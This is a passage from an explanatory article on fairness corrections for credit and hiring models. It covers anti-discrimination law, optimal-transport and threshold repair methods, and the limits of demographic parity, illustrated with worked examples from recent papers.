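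The law is most explicit about employment. A 1991 amendment to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring model's score counts as such a test, the ban covers both group thresholds and the quantile map. Lohaus and colleagues note that it applies even when the purpose is affirmative action.

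The amendment also forbids employers to "otherwise alter the results" of such tests on those grounds, but does not specify whether this includes a penalty during training. Lohaus and colleagues, who are computer scientists, argue that penalized networks are likely to be unlawful in many situations, because inferring someone's race or sex and acting on it can still be disparate treatment. They call for legal reform to allow such corrections.

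The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending on grounds that include race, sex and age. Regulation B, which implements it, also generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgage monitoring. These rules make it difficult to use any repair that needs to know an applicant's group, and they can leave a lender without the group labels that a training penalty requires.

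EU law gives organizations more freedom to correct indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact, according to Lohaus and colleagues. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act, as adopted, allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnic origin but not sex or age, which fall under the ordinary data protection rules. High-risk systems include most of those used for recruitment and for scoring consumers' creditworthiness.

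The permission applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, are inadequate for the purpose, and the provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These conditions suit a training penalty or an audit better than a quantile map, which requires every new applicant's group. The article does not specify whether a lender may look up an applicant's ethnic origin to repair an individual score.

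### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what a lender can change, what it knows about applicants and who else will use the result. In the table, "group" means knowing each person's group.

| Method | Need | Cost | Guarantee | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein penalty | control of training; group for the training data | one training run per penalty weight | none in advance; check the gaps on new data | the trained model only |
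| Adversary or critic on a representation | control of training; group for the training data | training and tuning two models, with unstable runs | none for an ordinary encoder | other models can use the representation, if stronger adversaries also fail |
| Repair of whole records | features and group, also for new applicants | one repair, but possibly a large loss of accuracy | parity at every threshold for models that use only the repaired features, up to sampling error | any model |
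| Group thresholds | scores and group, also for new applicants; past outcomes for equalized odds | a quick calculation; no retraining | the chosen criterion at one threshold, up to sampling error | any scoring model, with a new calculation when the threshold changes |
| Quantile map | scores and group, also for new applicants | one calculation; no retraining | parity at every threshold, up to sampling error; lowest squared error if the original scores are the best possible | any scoring model, with a new calculation when the score distributions change |

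## What equal score distributions do not guarantee

Strong demographic parity constrains only the distribution of scores in each group. It does not determine which members of a group get the high scores, how well the scores predict outcomes, or whether the distributions will still match when the applicants change.

### Similar applicants

*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) describes a lender that approves half of its male and half of its female applicants.

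| Income | Share of men | Share of women | Approval rate, men | Approval rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Low | 60% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Overall | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

At every income level, the approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for men than for women. The overall approval rates match only because the women who apply have higher incomes. Strong parity does not rule this out, because the decision, treated as a score of 0 or 1, has the same distribution for both sexes.

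Conditional demographic parity does rule it out. It requires the score to be independent of the group among people who have the same value of a "legitimate" feature, which the user chooses. In this example, the feature is income.

To train for this, Ghassemi and colleagues propose a penalty called FairLeap. It computes the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores at each income level, then averages the results. The average can weight all levels equally or give more weight to levels with more people. For the lender above, the ordinary W1 penalty is zero, but FairLeap with W1 gives 0.20 under any weighting.

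Their other penalty, FairBiT, transports income and score together and assigns a very high cost to matching people across income levels. It is harder to interpret when the groups' incomes differ. Here 60% of men but 10% of women have low incomes, so any transport plan must match at least half of the men with women at another income level. The paper's definition assigns such matches an infinite cost, which would make the distance infinite in its own loan example. FairBiT uses a large finite cost instead, so part of the penalty compares people with different incomes.

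The experiments used small neural networks on four datasets, including Adult and Communities and Crime. A model that uses only the legitimate features satisfies conditional parity automatically, but it predicted much worse. FairBiT and FairLeap generally gave the best combinations of accuracy and conditional parity, partly because each penalty minimizes one of the two disparity measures used in the comparison. An ordinary Wasserstein penalty did almost as well on the two classification tasks, but had a larger error at the same conditional disparity on the two regression tasks. Repairing features one at a time preserved accuracy but did not produce conditional parity.

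The best defence of unconditional parity is that income may itself reflect discrimination. Suppose the lender approves 70%, 50% and 30% of applicants at the three income levels, whatever their sex. This satisfies conditional parity, and the overall approval rates become 40% for men and 60% for women. If we swap the men's and women's incomes, the approval rate for women is 40%. If women earn less because employers underpay them, conditional parity carries that disadvantage into lending. Someone has to decide which differences between groups are legitimate, because the choice of distance between score distributions does not determine this.

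In *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (2022), Buyl and De Bie account for similarity between people without singling out a legitimate feature. They measure unfairness as the minimum transport cost of moving score between people until the model is fair, with a higher cost for moves between people whose features differ more. The optimal plan therefore shifts score between similar people. In some of their experiments, this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds. For demographic parity, however, they require only that groups have equal mean scores, and they acknowledge that a model meeting this requirement can still be unfair once a lender applies a threshold.

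### Combinations of attributes

Suppose equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women apply for a loan. The lender gives every Black man and every white woman a score of 0.8, and everyone else 0.3. Men and women then have the same score distribution, and so do Black and white applicants. But at a threshold of 0.5, the lender rejects every Black woman and every white man. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering.

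The obvious remedy is to treat each combination of protected attributes as its own group, as Jiang and colleagues did with sex and race on Adult. If all the combinations have the same score distribution, each sex and each race has it too. This approach becomes impractical with many attributes or with a continuous one such as age. Lee and colleagues instead combine a person's protected attributes into one list and penalize the distance covariance between that list and the score.

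They also tried a joint version of distance covariance that counts dependence among the protected attributes. A model can't change how age and ethnicity are related in its data, and where the two were strongly associated, the joint version behaved erratically at high penalty weights. The table gives test results for the first version. The divergence measures how far the subgroups' distributions are from the overall one, and the last column shows how much the subgroups' mean predictions differ.

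| Dataset and attributes | Prediction, before / after | Divergence, before / after | Difference in means, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: sex, ethnicity, age | accuracy 66.3% / 63.2% | 0.188 / 0.030 | 0.250 / 0.091 |
| Motor insurance: sex, region | deviance 0.545 / 0.549 (lower is better) | 0.028 / 0.002 | 0.081 / 0.006 |

On the insurance data, where the model did not use sex or region as inputs, the penalty removed more than 90% of both disparities and raised the prediction loss by less than 1%. On COMPAS, the divergence fell by 84%, but statistical tests still clearly rejected independence. Lee and colleagues expected this because they had deliberately chosen a mild penalty.

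Subgroup size probably explains some of the difference. The insurance data has 100,000 policies and 20 combinations of sex and region. The COMPAS training set has about 5,000 people, and two sexes, four ethnic categories and three age bands divide them into 24 subgroups averaging about 200 people each. Some are tiny, and only five men in the "other" ethnic category were over 65. Every added attribute multiplies the number of subgroups, so a guarantee for all of them soon depends on data from very few people in each.

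### Parity only above a cut-off

Full parity changes scores that may never affect a decision. A hospital that gives intensive monitoring to its highest-risk patients has little reason to equalize the scores of healthy people. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, therefore require equal distributions only above a cut-off α:

P(S > τ | A = a) = P(S > τ | A = b) for every τ ≥ α

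Their method is a score repair and needs each new person's group. Let p be the share of every group that will end up at or below α. The user can fix p or let the algorithm choose the value that adds the least squared error. The repair then depends on a person's rank within their own group:

- Above rank p, people get their score from the quantile map. If that score is not above α, the repair raises it to just above α.
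- Up to rank p, people keep their own score, unless it is higher than α, in which case it drops to α.

We can apply this to the six applicants used earlier, with α = 0.65 and p = 2/3.

| Rank in own group | Group a, before / after | Group b, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| lowest | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| middle | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.70 / 0.65 |
| highest | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.85 |

The extra squared error is 0.00125, a quarter of what full parity requires. The groups have equal approval rates at any threshold of 0.65 or higher.

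The argument for constraining all thresholds is that thresholds change. If this lender lowers its threshold to 0.60, it approves one applicant from group a and two from group b, the same 33-point gap as before the repair. The rule can also make parity fail abruptly, because everyone whose score it lowers to exactly 0.65 gains approval as soon as the threshold falls slightly below that.

Le Nhat and colleagues prove that the largest gap above α shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the calibration sample size, however poor the original model is. They tested the method with random forests on law school grades, Communities and Crime, and Californian house prices. Lowering α moved the error and the largest overall gap from the uncorrected model's values to those of full repair, so a user can choose how much of the score range to protect. I would set α at the lowest threshold the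 lender might plausibly use, including in a year when it wants to lend more. Tail-only parity doesn't suit an insurer that turns every score into a price, because differences anywhere in the score range can do harm.

### Groups with different base rates

The formula in the first section shows that demographic parity and equalized odds conflict for yes-or-no outcomes when base rates differ between groups. The formula holds at every threshold, so a score that satisfies both criteria at all thresholds carries no information about who will repay.

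del Barrio and colleagues state this conflict for outcomes of any kind, but with three possible outcomes it can disappear. Suppose 40% of group a default, 20% pay late and 40% pay on time, while the shares in group b are 30%, 40% and 30%. A lender that approves 20% of defaulters, 50% of late payers and 80% of punctual payers in both groups satisfies equalized odds. It also approves exactly half of each group.

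The conflict with calibration has no such exception. A group's base rate is an average of repayment rates over its scores:

base rate of a = Σ P(S = s | A = a) × P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a)

where the sum runs over all scores s. Strong parity makes the first factor the same in both groups, and calibration does the same for the second. If both hold, the base rates must be equal. So if base rates differ, no score can satisfy both, not even a useless one.

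The same equation gives the size of the failure: under strong parity, the difference in repayment rates between members of the two groups with the same score, averaged over all scores, equals the difference in base rates. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other would repay, the repayment rate at the same score is, on average, 20 percentage points higher in the first group.

Training for parity can also reverse an existing gap in error rates. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) tracks true positive rates for men and women while tightening a limit on the parity gap. In a logistic regression, the rate was 17 percentage points higher for men at the start and 3 points higher for women at the end. In a neural network, a gap of almost 9 points in men's favour became an equally large gap in women's favour. These rates were measured on inputs altered to mislead the models, so the gaps on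 ordinary data may differ.

One argument for accepting these conflicts is that the base rates in the data may be wrong. If the recorded outcomes are biased, losing calibration to them matters little. Del Barrio and colleagues recommend parity when the features are distorted versions of fair ones that nobody observed, and equalized odds when the recorded outcomes come from biased decisions. The second recommendation is hard to accept, because equalized odds takes the recorded outcomes as given.

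The other argument, which applies even when the outcomes are accurate, is that an institution may want to distribute opportunities equally, even at some loss to itself. It can then keep a calibrated estimate for each person for its own planning and use a repaired score to decide whom to approve. It should not present the repaired score as a probability. This argument is weaker when a wrong approval harms the applicant, such as when someone receives a loan they can't repay.

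### Whose decisions change

Two models can have the same accuracy and the same parity gap but make different decisions about the same people. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *When mitigating bias is unfair* with a model that favours men. One correction rejects a man whom the original model accepted, and another accepts a woman whom the original model rejected. Both reach the same accuracy and parity, but the first accepts a third of all applicants and the second accepts two thirds.

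One study used five datasets to compare several correction methods, all tuned to have similar accuracy and fairness. Of the people whose decisions changed from the original model's under at least one method, never more than 9% had their decisions changed under every method.

This overlap measure is strict, because a single method that changes few decisions keeps it low. On the Credit dataset, one method changed 0.4% of decisions on average and another changed 18%. The overlap could therefore not exceed about 2%, even if the second method changed every decision that the first did. On Adult, the number of decisions each method changed would have allowed an overlap of up to 45%, so the low figure there reflects real disagreement about whose decisions to change.

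Krco and colleagues also ran each method ten times. The table shows the share of people whose decisions changed in an average run and the share whose decisions changed in all ten.

| Method, for demographic parity | Adult, average run | Adult, all ten runs | COMPAS, average run | COMPAS, all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 11.6% | 4.2% | 16.5% | 1.5% |
| Learned fair representation | 11.7% | 2.4% | 24.5% | 3.3% |
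| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 18.9% | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.7% |
| Group thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 13.5% |
| Flipping uncertain decisions | 11.2% | 11.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% |

The two score repairs at the bottom affected nearly the same people each time. With an adversary, most of the changes depended on the random seed.

*Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in random forests trained with different seeds to predict students' performance. Without a correction, the models mostly gave the same prediction for each student. After a correction for equalized odds, they still did so for roughly half of the students, but for 20% their predictions were split almost evenly. The usual measures of accuracy and fairness did not reveal these disagreements.

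A fairness constraint can increase disagreement between equally accurate models. Long and colleagues give a simple example in which a classifier's one best threshold violates the fairness limit. The best permitted thresholds are one below it and one above it, with the same accuracy and disparity, so people whose scores fall between the two get a yes or a no depending on an arbitrary choice of threshold.

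The burden also falls more heavily on smaller groups. Changing one decision moves the approval rate by one percentage point in a group of 100, but by only 0.1 points in a group of 1,000. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports that, for this reason, decisions change more often for members of the smaller group when developers choose the fairest of several nearly equally accurate models. Those changes can be unfavorable. In *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), reweighting the data lowered the rate of positive predictions for a group with a higher base rate from 12.6% to 11.1% when that group was a minority, but by only 0.4 points when it was the majority. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) likewise finds that models disagree more for under-represented groups, and that disagreement increases after thresholds are adjusted to equalize accuracy.

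Long and colleagues propose averaging the scores of several corrected models, and prove that the probability of two such averages disagreeing falls exponentially as they include more models. The quantile map, which was not among the five methods in the table, also limits arbitrariness, because it determines whose scores change once the original scores and the target are fixed, except when scores are tied. But any arbitrariness in the original scores remains. The map also doesn't justify lowering some people's scores, so a lender has to defend those losses on other grounds.

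### A different population

Parity depends on the population as well as the model. If next year's applicants have different incomes or debts, the same model can produce a gap between groups. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, measure how large that gap could become by looking for the worst case among all populations within a Wasserstein distance δ of the sample. This distance is between whole populations, not between groups as in the earlier penalties.

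The five-applicant groups from the first section show how the audit works. At a threshold of 0.50, the lender approves three people from each group. For simplicity, let the score be the only feature. To open a gap in favour of group a, we can lower the scores of accepted members of group b to the threshold or raise the scores of rejected members of group a above it. The smallest change lowers a score of 0.55 in group b by 0.05. This shifts scores by an average of 0.005 across all ten people and creates a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates. With a larger δ, the algorithm continues with the next smallest change until it reaches the allowed distance. When groups differ in size, it also accounts for the fact that one decision changes the approval rate more in the smaller group.

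People near the threshold therefore determine how fragile parity is. If no feature vector can move further than δ, the worst gap is at most

measured gap + (share of people within δ of the decision boundary) / (smaller group's share of the population)

If 2% of people are that close and the smaller group makes up 10% of the population, a model with perfect parity could develop a gap of up to 20 points.

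Ehyaei and colleagues prove that the worst-case gap computed from a large enough sample is, with high probability, at least as large as the true gap in the population the sample came from. To cover a further shift in that population, one has to increase δ by a margin that shrinks as the sample grows.

The first experiment drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people from each of eight datasets. The measured disparities varied widely between samples, even when the model stayed the same. Some variation is unavoidable at this sample size. With two groups of 500 and approval rates of 50%, chance alone gives the gap a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The next experiment trained a new support vector machine on each sample from HELOC, a dataset of applications for home equity credit, and computed the model's worst-case gap with δ = 0.01. The worst-case gap was usually larger than the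 model's gap on the full dataset, as the theory predicts.

These experiments test the audit against sampling error, since every sample came from the same dataset as the "true" population. They don't show how well it works after a recession or a move to another country. The audit also assumes that group sizes and base rates stay fixed and that only the distribution of features changes. In a recession, repayment rates would change too, which matters especially for equalized odds. And a user has to choose δ without knowing how much the next population will differ.

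When the applicant population shifts, a lender can restore demographic parity by recomputing the quantile map from recent applicants. It need not predict the shift or wait for those applicants to repay or default. A lender using a training-time penalty would have to retrain the model. Recomputing the map requires enough recent applicants from the smallest group, and it restores only parity. The underlying scores still reflect how the old population repaid, so they may rank the new applicants badly.
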